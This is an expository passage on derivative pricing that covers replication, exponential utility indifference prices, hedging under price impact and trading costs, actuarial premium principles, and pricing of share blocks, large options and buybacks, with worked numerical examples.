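This argument depends on replication, which can fail because real prices jump. Pliska lists random volatility and the crash of October 19, 1987 among the problems with the standard model. If the stock in the example falls 20% overnight, the hedged seller loses $10.80 on the shares and gains only $6.78 as the option loses value. The net loss is about $4, or half the premium, and trading during the day could not have prevented it. Schachermayer warns that complete models may create an illusion that exact replication is possible in reality.

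### Utility drops out when replication works

An exponential utility maximiser's indifference price for a contract is the price that leaves them equally well off with or without it. If trading can replicate the payoff, this price equals the replication cost.

Take a seller with wealth x who receives p for a contract with payoff H, and let h be the cost of replicating it. Then H = h + G_H, where G_H is the trading gain of the replicating strategy. If the seller's total trading gain is G, final wealth is

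x + p + G - H = x + (p - h) + (G - G_H).

Subtracting the replicating strategy from any strategy gives another strategy, and every strategy can be reached this way. So the seller's problem is the same as without the contract, except that wealth is higher by the sure amount p - h. With exponential utility, a sure amount only rescales the score:

best expected utility with the contract = exp(-γ(p - h)) × best expected utility without it.

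The two are equal only if p = h. The same argument works for a buyer, and for any utility function under which the best attainable score rises with wealth. It requires only that trading can replicate this particular payoff. *Exact Solutions for Optimal Investment Strategies and Indifference Prices under Non-Differentiable Preferences* (Gaudenzi and Vellekoop, 2018) therefore introduces indifference prices for payoffs that nobody can replicate.

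In the one-step example with even odds and γ = 0.01, the seller would hold 2.31 shares without the option and holds 2.98 after selling it. The extra two thirds of a share is the hedge, and the indifference price is $6.67. A seller with exponential utility would refuse any premium for an unhedged one-year call, but accepts $7.97 when they can trade continuously in the Black-Scholes model.

The proof fails if the seller can't add the hedge freely. For example, if a borrowing limit caps the one-step seller at 2.5 shares, the indifference price rises to $6.90 and now depends on γ and on the odds.

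### Choosing a price in an incomplete market

When several pricing measures exist, each gives a price that allows no arbitrage. In the three-outcome market, the call struck at $100 has an average payoff of 30q, which gives the same range of $0 to $15 as before. The fundamental theorems don't determine which price in that range to use. Exponential utility gives one way to choose, which for small trades is to use the minimal entropy measure. Most dealers instead rely on the market prices of related contracts.

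Lorig calibrates the pricing measure by supposing that the call struck at $100 trades at $10. Then 30q = 10, so q = 1/3 and each outcome has probability 1/3 under the pricing measure. A put struck at $90 pays $20 if the stock falls to $70, so it should cost $6.67. A portfolio that is short two thirds of a share, long two thirds of a call and holds $66.67 in cash costs the same and matches the put's payoff in all three outcomes. In practice, dealers calibrate in the same way with dozens of quoted options and a model with several parameters, which they set to reproduce the quotes as closely as possible.

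Calibration depends on which outcomes the model allows. If the model also allows a crash to $40 and the call still costs $10, the probability of $130 is still 1/3, but the other probabilities can vary, and the put can cost anything between $6.67 and $8.33. Two dealers, one using three outcomes and the other four, can therefore match every quote and still disagree by as much as 25% about the put. If a put struck at $70 also traded, its price would determine the probability of a crash, and so the price of the first put, because it pays only in the crash. So calibration is most reliable for contracts that resemble those already trading, and least reliable for unusual ones, for which a client is most likely to need a dealer.

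Dealers also recalibrate every day, which changes parameters that the model and yesterday's hedge treat as fixed. The quotes may be good only for small trades.

Banks cover these gaps with reserves. A dealer might value the put at $6.67, charge the client more, and hold back part of the difference, perhaps the full $1.67 gap between the two models, until the put expires. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the method's appeal, because the size of the reserve depends on how many models the bank considers and how badly it wants to avoid a loss. If the bank sets the reserve at γ/2 times the variance left after hedging, it is using the mean-variance criterion. For the call in the three-outcome market, when no other option trades, the best hedge leaves a variance of 50, so γ = 0.01 would add 25 cents to the $10 average. A defender of risk-neutral valuation can reply that preferences affect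 only the 25 cents and market prices determine the rest. This argument is strong when the hedge removes most of the risk, which it does not for a fire insurance policy.

### When hedging moves the price

*When Hedging Changes the Payoff* (Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2026) obtains exact replication for calls and puts with trading costs and price impact, both of which critics often say replication assumes away.

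In their model, holding Δ shares moves the market price by λΔ. This changes the hedge and also the payoff, because the option pays according to the market price that the hedger has moved. The seller of N calls needs a holding that replicates a payoff which depends on that same holding. In the one-step example this means

Δ = N(120 + λΔ - 100)/30, so Δ = 20N/(30 - λN).

The formula holds as long as the hedge doesn't push the lower price above $100. Suppose every purchase takes place at the average of the prices before and after it, which Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt call midpoint execution. The cost per call then works out at 200/(30 - λN). A dealer who buys calls from clients hedges by selling shares, which pushes the price the other way. With λ = $0.02 per share:

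| Number of calls | Dealer's cost per call sold | Most the dealer can pay per call bought |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.71 | $6.62 |
| 100 | $7.14 | $6.25 |
| 500 | $10.00 | $5.00 |

The hedge is still perfect. For 100 calls, the dealer starts with $714.29 and borrows the rest of the money needed to buy 71.43 shares. If the stock rises, its market price is $121.43 and the calls pay $2,142.86, which is exactly what the dealer has left after selling the shares and repaying the loan. If the stock falls, the calls pay nothing and selling the shares raises just enough to repay the loan.

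In continuous time, Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt prove that replication works under midpoint execution for payoffs such as calls and puts, and that it never costs less than it would without price impact. When the interest rate is zero, the seller of N calls trades as if the stock were perfectly liquid and the strike were λN lower. For 100 one-year calls with λ = $0.02, the effective strike is $98 and each call costs $8.93 instead of $7.97.

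Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt also tested the one-step model on call options on SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, with one day left to expiry, using data from January to June 2025. They estimated trading costs from the market for the fund itself, then compared the model's spread between buying and selling prices with the spread in the options market. The model accounted for 85% of the typical spread for strikes within 0.5% of the fund's price, 36% for strikes within 2%, and 4.5% over all strikes. So hedging costs seem to explain most of the spread for options where the hedge is large and uncertain, and very little of it for the rest. They suggest that poor liquidity in the distant strikes may explain the remainder.

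The method fails for some contracts because no holding is consistent with its own effect on the price. A digital call, for example, pays a fixed sum if the stock ends at or above the strike. Suppose it pays $3,000 at a strike of $91, in the one-step market with λ = $0.02. If the contract pays only after a rise, the hedge is 3,000/30 = 100 shares. But holding 100 shares raises the lower price from $90 to $92, so the contract also pays after a fall and needs no hedge. Without the hedge, the lower price returns to $90, the contract pays only after a rise, and the dealer needs the 100 shares again.

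The result answers the objection about trading costs better than critics would have expected, because the seller still needs no utility function. But the price now depends on the size of the trade, so the price of a book is no longer the sum of the prices of its contracts, and a dealer who already holds a large position will quote differently from one who doesn't. The randomness in the model still comes from a stock that the hedger can trade at every moment. Jumps and risks that no traded asset shares, such as the factory fire, still leave the market incomplete.

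## The case for exponential utility indifference prices

Suppose a supplier offers to pay a school's gas bill for January, whatever it comes to, in return for a fixed fee today. The bill is normally distributed with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000. Part of the uncertainty comes from the price of gas, which the supplier can hedge with futures, and the rest comes from the weather, which it cannot hedge.

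The economic argument for indifference prices starts from the risk that remains after hedging. Someone has to bear that risk, and a risk-averse person wants payment for it. The amount depends on the person, the risks they already hold and how much more they take on.

Risk-neutral valuation offers little help here unless a similar contract already trades. In 2001 Friedrich Hubalek and Walter Schachermayer studied an option on an untraded asset that moves closely with a traded one. They proved that the absence of arbitrage, or riskless profit, does not restrict the option's price, which is why Henderson and Hobson (2002) turned to utility. The gas bill has the same problem, since any fee would be free of arbitrage if the futures had a correlation of 0.99 with the bill, but only one would be if the correlation were exactly 1. The supplier's risk is nearly the same in both cases, so a sensible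 fee should be nearly the same too.

### Buyer's and seller's prices

Stewart Hodges and Anthony Neuberger proposed the definition in 1989, for options in markets with trading costs. Let V(x) be the highest expected utility that an agent with wealth x can reach by trading. Let V_s(x) be the highest they can reach if they must also pay out B, the contract's payoff, at time T. The seller's indifference price p_s is the fee that exactly makes up for the obligation:

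V_s(x + p_s) = V(x).

The buyer's indifference price p_b solves V_b(x - p_b) = V(x), where V_b is the counterpart of V for someone who will receive B. The agent trades optimally on both sides of each equation, so the price already allows for hedging. Lorig notes that the expectations use the actual probabilities, not a pricing measure.

These prices are limits on the fee each party will accept. The seller gains from any fee above p_s and the buyer from any fee below p_b, so a deal is possible when p_b is higher than p_s. Barrieu and El Karoui (2018) note in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures* that an indifference price is not a transaction price.

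With exponential utility, wealth factors out of both value functions. Write G for the total gain from trading, and let

v₀ = min E[exp(-γG)] and v_s = min E[exp(-γ(G - B))],

where each minimum is over trading strategies. Then V(x) = -exp(-γx)v₀ and V_s(x + p_s) = -exp(-γ(x + p_s))v_s. Setting them equal cancels exp(-γx) and leaves

p_s = (1/γ)(ln v_s - ln v₀).

For the buyer, with v_b = min E[exp(-γ(G + B))], the same steps give p_b = (1/γ)(ln v₀ - ln v_b). The price is the difference between the certainty equivalents with and without the contract. *Indifference pricing and hedging in stochastic volatility models* (Grasselli and Hurd, 2004) shows that with other utility functions, the price appears on both sides of its own formula, because the fee makes the seller richer and so changes how much they mind the risk.

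The formula also holds with trading costs. Arzel and Lehdili find that the gap between the seller's and buyer's prices of an option then widens with both the costs and γ. As the costs vanish, both prices converge to the Black-Scholes price.

### What the gas contract costs

Let the supplier have γ = 0.0005 per dollar, which is a risk tolerance of $2,000, and suppose at first that it cannot trade anything related to the bill. Then v₀ = 1 and v_s = E[exp(γB)]. By the formula for normal payoffs,

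p_s = 10,000 + ½ × 0.0005 × 2,000² = $11,000.

A buyer with the same γ and no gas bill would be taking on risk by buying the contract, so they would pay at most $9,000 and would never trade with the seller. The school already owes the bill, so buying the contract replaces a random payment with a fixed one. If the school has the same γ, it will pay up to $11,000.

An agent who already holds a random position W compares W with W - B. For normal payoffs, the earlier formula for adding one payoff to another then gives the seller's price:

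p_s = E[B] + (γ/2)Var(B) - γ·cov(W, B).

| What the seller already holds | Lowest fee |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the bill | $11,000 |
| An obligation from having sold the same contract before | $13,000 |
| An asset that will pay exactly the amount of the bill | $9,000 |

A seller of two contracts on the same bill asks $24,000 ($11,000 for the first and $13,000 for the second) because doubling the payoff quadruples its variance. Henderson and Hobson (2004), in *Utility Indifference Pricing*, put this nonlinearity first among the appealing properties of indifference prices, since a seller who takes on twice the risk should want more than twice the payment.

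The price also depends on how many people share the risk. Gerber (1974), in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles*, worked out how several insurers with exponential utility should divide a risk to minimize the total premium. Each should take a share proportional to its risk tolerance, and the group then charges what a single company would charge if its tolerance were the sum of theirs. Ten suppliers with γ = 0.0005 would each take a tenth of the gas bill and ask $1,010, or $10,100 in total.

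Now let the supplier trade gas futures that have a correlation of 0.8 with the bill and no risk premium, so that they gain nothing on average. The best hedge is a futures position with a standard deviation of 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600. The part of the bill that the futures don't cover has a standard deviation of $2,000 × √(1 - 0.64) = $1,200, and the fee falls to

10,000 + ½ × 0.0005 × 1,200² = $10,360.

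The fee is $10,020 at a correlation of 0.99 and $10,000, the cost of replication, at a correlation of 1. So the price moves smoothly to the complete-market price as the hedge improves.

If the school cannot trade futures, it and the supplier have $640 to divide between them. If the school can trade futures as easily as the supplier, its limit also drops to $10,360, and the contract benefits neither side unless the supplier has a higher risk tolerance or can share the weather risk with others.

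When the futures have a risk premium, the hedge earns money on average. Suppose their average gain over the month is a tenth of a standard deviation. The supplier would hold some futures for their return even without the contract, and the hedge adds $1,600 of standard deviation to that position. This addition earns $160 on average, so the fee falls to $10,200.

### Payoffs on assets that nobody can trade

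The gas example has a single trading date and a normal payoff, but a closed formula also exists for continuous trading and other payoffs. Henderson's *Valuation of Claims on Nontraded Assets Using Utility Maximization* (2002) derives it for an asset with lognormal prices. Musiela and Zariphopoulou's *An example of indifference prices under exponential preferences* (2004) allows the non-traded quantity to follow almost any diffusion (a random process without jumps).

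As before, let the non-traded quantity Y follow dY = g dt + β dW, and let its shocks have a correlation of ρ with those of a stock whose average return μ and volatility σ are constant. Interest is zero, and the contract pays B(Y) at time T. The earlier equation for the certainty equivalent C of an investor who trades the stock applies both with and without the contract. Subtracting one case from the other removes the term for the stock's own return and gives the seller's price p(t, y):

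p_t + (g - ρμβ/σ)p_y + ½β²p_yy + (γ/2)(1 - ρ²)β²p_y² = 0, with p(T, y) = B(y).

Someone who could not trade at all would face the same equation with ρ = 0. Access to the stock therefore makes only two changes. It replaces the average drift of Y by its drift under a pricing measure Q, and it replaces γ by γ(1 - ρ²). The price is what a seller with that lower risk aversion, and no access to the stock, would charge if Y followed Q:

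p = [1/(γ(1 - ρ²))] · ln E^Q[exp(γ(1 - ρ²)B(Y_T))].

To check this, set w = exp(kp) and differentiate. The equation for p turns into

w_t + (g - ρμβ/σ)w_y + ½β²w_yy = 0

if k = γ(1 - ρ²), because only then does the square that comes from differentiating the exponential twice match the quadratic term. By this equation, w is again a running forecast, under Q, of its own final value, exp(kB(Y_T)).

As before, 1 - ρ² is the share of the variance that the stock can't offset, and the seller needs payment only for that share. The price formula multiplies γ by this share, so the charge for risk shrinks in proportion only if the payoff is normal. For a contract that pays $10,000 if the gas bill ends above $10,000 and nothing otherwise, a seller with γ = 0.0005 who can't hedge asks $8,627. If the seller can trade continuously in futures with a correlation of 0.8 and no risk premium, the price falls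 to $6,999. Hedging therefore cuts the charge above the average payment of $5,000 by 45%, compared with 64% for a normal payoff.

The seller hedges by holding ρβp_y/σ dollars of the stock on top of the usual Merton position. Musiela and Zariphopoulou split the final payoff into the price, the gains on this hedge and a leftover risk. They show that the leftover risk, combined with the part of the price that pays for it, has constant expected utility over the life of the contract. In the one-date gas example, the supplier that charges $10,360 ends with $360 on average and a standard deviation of $1,200, which is worth exactly zero when γ = 0.0005.

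The formula needs the payoff to depend only on Y and the stock's average return and volatility to be constant. If the payoff also depends on the stock, Musiela and Zariphopoulou find no closed form. Two extensions have succeeded. Grasselli and Hurd let the stock's volatility be random and obtain a similar formula for contracts that pay according to volatility alone. Frei and Schweizer (2008), in *Exponential utility indifference valuation in two Brownian settings with stochastic correlation*, let the correlation itself vary at random. They prove that the formula keeps its shape, with 1 - ρ² replaced by some number between its lowest and highest possible values. If the correlation between gas futures and the bill wanders between 0.7 and 0.9, the fee therefore lies between $10,190 and $10,510. (The theorem needs a bounded payoff, so the contract should cap the bill at some very high amount.)

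### The price as a cautious forecast

The entropy formula for the certainty equivalent gives a second way to compute these prices, and this one works in any incomplete market. Fix a trading strategy with gain G. The seller's certainty equivalent of G - B is the minimum over alternative probabilities Q of

E_Q[G] - E_Q[B] + (1/γ)H(Q|P),

where H(Q|P) is the relative entropy of Q with respect to the actual probabilities P. The seller then chooses the best strategy. If some traded asset gains or loses on average under Q, the seller can make E_Q[G] as large as they like by buying or short-selling enough of it, so this Q cannot be the worst case. Only pricing measures remain, and under those E_Q[G] is zero for every strategy. Without the contract, the worst case is the pricing measure with the smallest relative entropy, Q^E, called the minimal entropy measure. Subtracting one case from the other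 gives

p_s = max over pricing measures Q of { E_Q[B] - (1/γ)[H(Q|P) - H(Q^E|P)] }.

The argument swaps the seller's maximum and the minimum over Q, a step that needs proof. *Pricing Via Utility Maximization and Entropy* (Rouge and El Karoui, 2000) and *Exponential Hedging and Entropic Penalties* (Delbaen, Grandits and colleagues, 2002) established the connection between the price and entropy.

As in the case without trading, the seller's price is the highest expected payoff after subtracting a penalty, but now only pricing measures are considered. The penalty in square brackets is zero at Q^E and positive at every other pricing measure. As γ tends to zero, the price therefore tends to the expected payoff under Q^E. As γ grows, it tends to the highest expected payoff under any pricing measure, which is the cost of the cheapest portfolio that covers the payoff in every outcome.

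In the earlier three-outcome call example, the stock ends at $130, $100 or $70 with equal probability. The seller's best hedge is half a share for every γ. Before counting the price of the call, this hedge leaves the seller $15 short if the stock moves and with no gain or loss if it doesn't, so the indifference price is (1/γ) ln[(1 + 2exp(15γ))/3]. Any pricing measure gives the $130 and $70 outcomes the same probability, q.

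| γ per dollar | Buyer's price | Seller's price | Worst-case q for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 33% |
| 0.01 | $9.75 | $10.25 | 35% |
| 0.1 | $7.30 | $12.00 | 45% |
| 1 | $1.10 | $14.59 | 50% |

The table also shows how the price per unit rises with the size of the trade. Mania and Schweizer (2005), in *Dynamic Exponential Utility Indifference Valuation*, prove that the seller's indifference price for n units at risk aversion γ is n times the price for one unit at risk aversion nγ. A dealer with γ = 0.01 therefore asks $10.25 for one call, $12.00 each for ten and $14.59 each for a hundred. The price per unit is close to the expectation under Q^E for a small trade and close to the cost of covering every outcome for a very large one.

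Q^E differs from the actual probabilities whenever the stock has a risk premium. If the three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the call pays $12 on average, but its expected payoff under Q^E is $8.79. A dealer with a tiny γ would therefore sell one for little more than $8.79. Most of the $3.21 difference comes from the half share in the hedge, which earns $3 on average.

For markets where news arrives without jumps, Mania and Schweizer also find the limits of the part of the seller's trading that is due to the contract. As γ tends to zero, it tends to the squared-error hedge of Föllmer and Sondermann, computed under Q^E. As γ grows, it tends to the cheapest strategy that covers the payoff for certain. These results are for bounded payoffs, but the uncapped gas bill has no highest value, so its fee rises without limit as γ grows.

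### Pricing independent risks separately

Actuaries derive the same formula from the principle of zero utility, which sets the premium P for a random claim S so that the insurer is as well off with the policy as without it: E[u(P - S)] = u(0). With exponential utility the premium is (1/γ) ln E[exp(γS)], which is the seller's indifference price when there is nothing to trade.

Gerber asked when the premium for two independent risks together equals the sum of their separate premiums. With exponential utility it does, because E[exp(γ(S₁ + S₂))] is the product of two expectations, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If two schools in different countries have independent gas bills, the supplier asks $22,000 for both contracts, compared with $24,000 for two contracts on one bill. It can therefore quote a price to the second school without checking what it promised the first.

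The surprising part is the converse, that among risk-averse utility functions only the exponential one has this property (the linear, risk-neutral one has it too). To prove it, scale u so that u(0) = 0 and u'(0) = 1. A claim of size z that occurs with a tiny probability q has a premium of about -q·u(-z). Additivity then fixes the premium for many such risks together, so when the number of claims is random with a Poisson distribution and mean λ, the premium must be -λu(-z). The zero-utility equation has to hold at this premium for every λ. Differentiating it twice at λ = 0 gives

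u(-2z) = 2u(-z)u'(-z) - u''(0)u(-z)² for every z > 0,

which only linear and exponential functions satisfy.

The variance principle, which adds a multiple of the variance to the expected claim, also gives an additive premium, without using a utility function. Gerber rejects it because it ignores skewness and its premium can exceed the largest possible claim. With a loading of 0.3 and a claim of 0 or 10, each equally likely, the variance premium is 12.50, while the exponential premium that agrees with it for small risks is 8.85. Goovaerts and De Vylder (1979), in *A Note on Iterative Premium Calculation Principles*, credit Gerber with a companion theorem about premiums computed in two stages, first for the claim given partial information, then for the resulting premium. A zero-utility premium is the same in two stages as in one, which is the insurance form of time consistency, only if the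 utility is linear or exponential.

Gerber's paper also suggests how a company might choose γ, which few people could name directly. Suppose an insurer with initial reserves x takes on a new, independent set of risks each year and always charges the exponential premium. Then E[exp(-γ(P - S))] = 1 each year, so the average of exp(-γ × reserves) stays at its starting value, exp(-γx). Since exp(-γ × reserves) exceeds 1 when reserves fall below zero, the probability that this ever happens is less than exp(-γx). A company that holds $9,210 and accepts a 1% chance of eventual ruin can use γ = 0.0005. If its risks are independent from year to year, a company can therefore base γ on the chance of ruin it will accept, which its board of directors already discusses.

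The premium also depends on how uncertain the insurer is about the risk. Suppose claims of a fixed size z arrive at an unknown rate θ, and the insurer's uncertainty about θ has a gamma distribution, whose tail falls like exp(-cθ) for large θ. Each year of observation adds 1 to c, so c acts like years of data. The premium for a year's cover is finite only if c exceeds exp(γz) - 1. With γ = 0.0005, an insurer needs the equivalent of more than about 1.7 years of data to cover claims of $2,000 and 19 years to cover claims of $6,000. Gerber calls a risk with no finite premium uninsurable, and shows that once such a risk becomes insurable, it stays insurable whatever claims come in.

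### Why exponential and not another utility function

Much of this argument holds for any concave utility function. Henderson and Hobson show that indifference prices stay within the no-arbitrage range, equal the replication cost when the contract can be replicated, and, for a seller with no earlier exposure, rise more than in proportion to the amount sold. These are economic reasons to use indifference prices, but they don't favour the exponential form.

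Additivity for independent risks singles out exponential utility, and so does time consistency combined with the rule that a sure dollar is worth a dollar. A large firm wants both because many of its people must quote prices at once without consulting each other, and because it doesn't want to regret tomorrow a price it set today.

Another economic reason to use exponential utility is that a seller can end up owing money, and exponential utility is defined for negative wealth while power utility is not. Henderson shows that someone with power utility who sells a call on a non-traded asset has an expected utility of minus infinity at any fee, because no hedge can guarantee that they stay solvent. Exponential utility gives a finite expected utility for the normally distributed gas bill, but it also gives minus infinity for selling a call on a lognormal price.

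People disagree about how bad this is. Musiela and Zariphopoulou, in *Indifference Prices and Related Measures*, suggest that it may count in favour of exponential utility, since a firm may want its pricing rule to refuse promises with no upper limit. Henderson and Hobson count it as a disadvantage and propose the utility function

U(x) = (1/κ)(1 + κx - √(1 + κ²x²)), with κ > 0,

which is close to a straight line for large losses and so gives such calls a finite price. In practice a cap on the payoff is enough. Take the one-year call from the mean-variance example, sold unhedged by someone with γ = 0.01. The infinite price comes entirely from stock prices above roughly $48,000. With the payoff capped at $1,000, the seller asks $8.92, and raising the cap to $10,000 doesn't change this by a cent.

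The other reasons are mostly convenience. Henderson obtained an exact price for exponential utility but only a series approximation for power utility, whose equation has one more variable and no known solution. *Log-optimality with small liability stream* (2026) cites closed-form results as the attraction of exponential utility, but notes that explicit prices are sometimes unavailable even then. Barrieu and El Karoui began with exponential utility and found that their results on hedging and sharing risk needed only a few properties of its certainty equivalent, such as the rule about sure amounts. The results therefore hold for a wide family of risk measures, and for those purposes the exponential form is just the easiest member to compute with.

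Choosing exponential utility for convenience changes the price little when a contract is small compared with the seller's or buyer's wealth. Henderson compared a buyer with power utility and $500 to one with exponential utility and the same absolute risk aversion at that wealth. For a single call on a $100 non-traded asset, the two charges for risk were extremely close, and both were under 1% of the price. The exponential price falls steadily as the buyer's risk aversion rises. With power utility, Henderson found that the price also falls when risk aversion becomes very low, because the buyer then takes such large positions in the traded asset that wealth may come close to zero.

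The price's independence from wealth is harder to classify. It removes a variable, and Musiela and Zariphopoulou welcome it because everyone with the same γ then quotes the same price. But it also implies that a supplier would ask $11,000 for the gas contract whether it had $20,000 in the bank or $20 million. If the richer supplier tolerates more risk, it should use a smaller γ, and the formula can't determine how much smaller.

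## Contracts priced with exponential utility

The gas supplier chose one hedge and then waited for one payment, but many contracts leave their holder with decisions to make until the last day, such as how fast to trade or when to deliver. Exponential utility makes these contracts easier to price because wealth drops out of the calculation. Researchers have used it to price blocks of shares, large options, share repurchases and batteries. All of these prices are calculated from models, and none of the studies tests whether any bank or trader sets prices this way. Economists have also used exponential utility to explain the form of a pay contract.

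### A block of shares

A fund that doesn't want to sell 200,000 shares itself can sell the whole block to a dealer at a discount. The dealer then bears the price risk and can remove it only by selling. The dealer controls the selling speed, v shares per day. The discount that Guéant derives is the smallest value of I(q) in the liquidation problem.

If the dealer has no deadline, the discount depends only on the number of shares q, and we can find it without working out the schedule first. Call it θ(q). Over a short time dt the dealer sells v dt shares, pays an execution cost of (ηv²/V) dt and bears a risk charge of ½γσ²q² dt. A block of q - v dt shares remains. The discount has to cover all of this:

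θ(q) = min over v of { (ηv²/V + ½γσ²q²) dt + θ(q - v dt) }.

Since θ(q - v dt) is θ(q) - vθ'(q) dt, this becomes

min over v of { ηv²/V - vθ'(q) } + ½γσ²q² = 0.

The best speed is v = Vθ'(q)/(2η), and the minimum is -Vθ'(q)²/(4η). So θ'(q) = q√(2ηγσ²/V), and integrating from zero gives

θ(q) = q² · √(ηγσ²/(2V)).

For the fund's block, with the market figures from the liquidation example and γ = 0.000003, the discount is about $4,650, or 2.3 cents a share. When the dealer sells at the best speed, the expected execution cost and the charge for risk are equal at every moment, so each makes up half the discount. A one-day deadline adds less than a dollar, since a dealer this risk averse sells nearly everything on the first day even without one. If the dealer is a tenth as risk averse, the discount is $1,470 without a deadline and $1,630 with one. Doubling the block quadruples the discount.

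Guéant also works through a more realistic case, roughly modelled on the French oil company Total. A dealer with risk aversion γ = 0.000001 per euro buys a block of 500,000 shares, a tenth of a day's volume, priced at €40 each. Execution costs rise less steeply than in the quadratic model. The discount comes to about €33,100, or 0.165% of the block's value. Of this, €24,200 covers the permanent price drop caused by the dealer's own selling, and €2,000 covers a fixed charge per share. Only the remaining €6,900 depends on γ. Halving γ lowers that part to €5,300 and doubling it raises it to €9,100, so the whole discount ranges only from €31,400 to €35,300.

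For a dealer who can't name a γ, Guéant suggests asking a trader for the smallest acceptable discount on some block and solving for γ. The dealer can then use that γ to price other blocks consistently with the first. But it comes from the trader's judgment of the first price, so it can't justify that price.

### A large call option

Guéant and Pu (2013), in *Option pricing and hedging with execution costs and market impact*, consider a bank that sells a call option on 20 million shares of a stock that trades 4 million shares a day. To replicate the option, the bank would have to adjust its stock holding continuously, and each adjustment on this scale costs money. The bank therefore lets its holding drift away from the replicating one, which leaves it with risk it can't hedge. The control is again the trading speed v, with purchases now counted as positive.

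The share price follows arithmetic Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ in euros. Guéant and Pu chose it because exponential utility does not work well with lognormal prices, and they warn that the choice matters for long maturities. Cash drops out, so the indifference price θ depends only on the date, the number of shares held q and the share price S. It satisfies

θ_t + μθ_S + ½σ²θ_SS + min over v of { vθ_q + V·L(v/V) } + ½γσ² · exp(r(T - t)) · (θ_S - q)² - rθ - (μ - rS)q = 0.

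Here is what each part does:

- θ_t + μθ_S + ½σ²θ_SS is the average rate at which the price changes as time passes and the stock moves. In a frictionless market, this and the two interest terms make up the ordinary pricing equation.
- The minimum is the cost of trading. Buying at speed v costs V·L(v/V) per day. If the bank holds too few shares, θ_q is negative, and each share bought lowers the cost of the obligation. The bank buys until the saving on one more share equals its execution cost.
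- The squared term is the penalty for hedging error. When the stock moves by one euro, the obligation changes by θ_S and the hedge by q. The variance of the mismatch is σ²(θ_S - q)² per day, and exponential utility charges γ/2 times this variance.
- rθ is interest on the price itself, which the bank can invest.
- (μ - rS)q is what q shares earn on average, minus the interest on the cash that they tie up.

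If there is no option, no interest and no drift, θ_S is zero and only the trading cost and the penalty remain. The resulting equation is the one for the block of shares, with the sign of v reversed.

In Guéant and Pu's example, the stock costs €45 and has a daily standard deviation of €0.60, the option has a strike of €45 and lasts 63 trading days, and γ is 0.0000002 per euro. Holding one million shares more or fewer than θ_S carries a risk penalty of €36,000 a day, while buying a million shares in one day incurs about €35,000 in trading costs. The bank therefore has good reason to correct an error of this size over a day or so. It can correct a gap of 100,000 shares more slowly, because the penalty is only €360 a day.

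The frictionless price is €1.90 per share. With execution costs it is €2.06, which adds €3.2 million to the price of the whole option. This assumes that the client hands over 10 million shares at the start, at the market price, so that the bank begins with the right hedge. Other assumptions raise the price by much more:

| Case | Price per share |
|---|---|
| No execution costs | €1.90 |
| Execution costs, bank starts with 10 million shares | €2.06 |
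| Bank starts with no shares | €2.18 |
| Bank may trade at most half the market's volume | €2.10 |
| The same limit, and bank starts with no shares | €2.65 |
| The same limit, bank starts with 10 million shares and settles in cash | €2.40 |
| The bank's trades also move the price permanently | €2.69 |

Cash settlement is expensive because the bank has to sell its hedge if the option ends in the money, while with physical delivery it hands the shares to the client. Risk aversion has a smaller effect than some of these practical details. Raising γ from 0.00000001 to 0.000005, a factor of 500, increases the price from €1.96 to €2.52. The price per share also rises with the size of the option. Doubling the number of shares has the same effect on the price per share as both doubling γ and halving the market's volume.

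The hedge changes less steadily with γ. A nearly risk-neutral bank barely reacts to the stock price, because it mainly wants to deliver the shares cheaply. As γ rises, its holding follows the frictionless hedge more closely. But at very high values of γ, the bank again stays close to 10 million shares, half of what it might have to deliver, to avoid the risk of buying shares it will later have to sell.

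Guéant and Pu compared their strategy with delta hedging, in which the bank adjusts to the frictionless hedge at regular intervals and pays the execution costs. Over 10,000 simulated price paths, their strategy cost about as much on average as delta hedging with 40 adjustments, but the variance of its cost was much lower. Delta hedging did not achieve a variance that low at any frequency. Adjusting more often reduces the hedging error at first, but after a point it raises the variance because the execution costs become large and uncertain. The comparison favours their strategy because the simulated prices came from the model it was built for. Its advantage could be smaller with real prices, which jump and change volatility.

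For smaller trades, the main cost is proportional to the value traded. Arzel and Lehdili study a seller who pays a fraction λ of the value of every trade. The seller should leave the holding alone while it is within a distance h of the frictionless hedge. This range is called the no-transaction band. A rough calculation gives h for small λ. Let σ now be the volatility of the stock's percentage returns, and let the frictionless hedge change by Γ shares when the stock moves by a dollar.

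The gap between the holding and the frictionless hedge then behaves like a random walk between -h and h, with a variance of Γ²σ²S² per year. It is about equally likely to be anywhere in the band, so its average square is h²/3, and the risk charge averages γσ²S²h²/6 a year. Keeping the gap inside the band takes trades of Γ²σ²S²/(2h) shares a year, each of which costs λS. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

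h³ = 3λSΓ²/(2γ).

Whalley and Wilmott derived this formula in 1997. For the one-year call on a $100 stock with 20% volatility, with γ = 0.01 and costs of 0.1%, h is 0.18. The frictionless hedge is 0.54 of a share at the start, so the seller trades only if the holding is below 0.36 or above 0.72. Raising trading costs tenfold only doubles the width of the band. In Arzel and Lehdili's calculations, scaled to this stock price, the seller asks $8.12 and the buyer pays at most $7.80 when costs are 0.1%, compared with $7.97 without costs.

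When costs are 5%, working backward on a grid gives a seller's price of $11.75, while a neural network that learns to hedge from simulated prices gives $8.88. Arzel and Lehdili leave the difference as an open question. But a seller who never trades would charge $8.92 (this would be infinite if the grid didn't cap the stock price). Not trading is always allowed, so the best strategy can't lead to a higher price, and the grid figure must be wrong.

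They also price a call spread, which pays the amount by which the stock ends above $90, up to $20. It is worth $9.32 without transaction costs. With costs of 5%, the neural network gives $9.68 if the seller hedges the spread as one contract and $11.16 if the seller prices its two calls separately. Hedging the calls separately adds unnecessary costs because the two hedges partly cancel. Higher costs barely raise the joint price above $9.68, since a seller who doesn't hedge at all would charge about that much.

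### Accelerated share repurchases

Companies often announce share buybacks and then don't finish them. Guéant (2014), in *Optimal execution of ASR contracts with fixed notional*, describes how more companies now commit to buybacks through an accelerated share repurchase, or ASR. In one version, a bank has to deliver a fixed number of shares Q. The firm pays the average market price from the start of the contract to the delivery date, which the bank chooses from a list. Guéant, Pu and Royer (2013), in *Accelerated Share Repurchase*, price this version.

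If the delivery date were fixed at day 60, the bank could remove all the price risk by buying Q/60 shares each day. Apart from execution costs, it would spend Q times the average price, which is what the firm pays.

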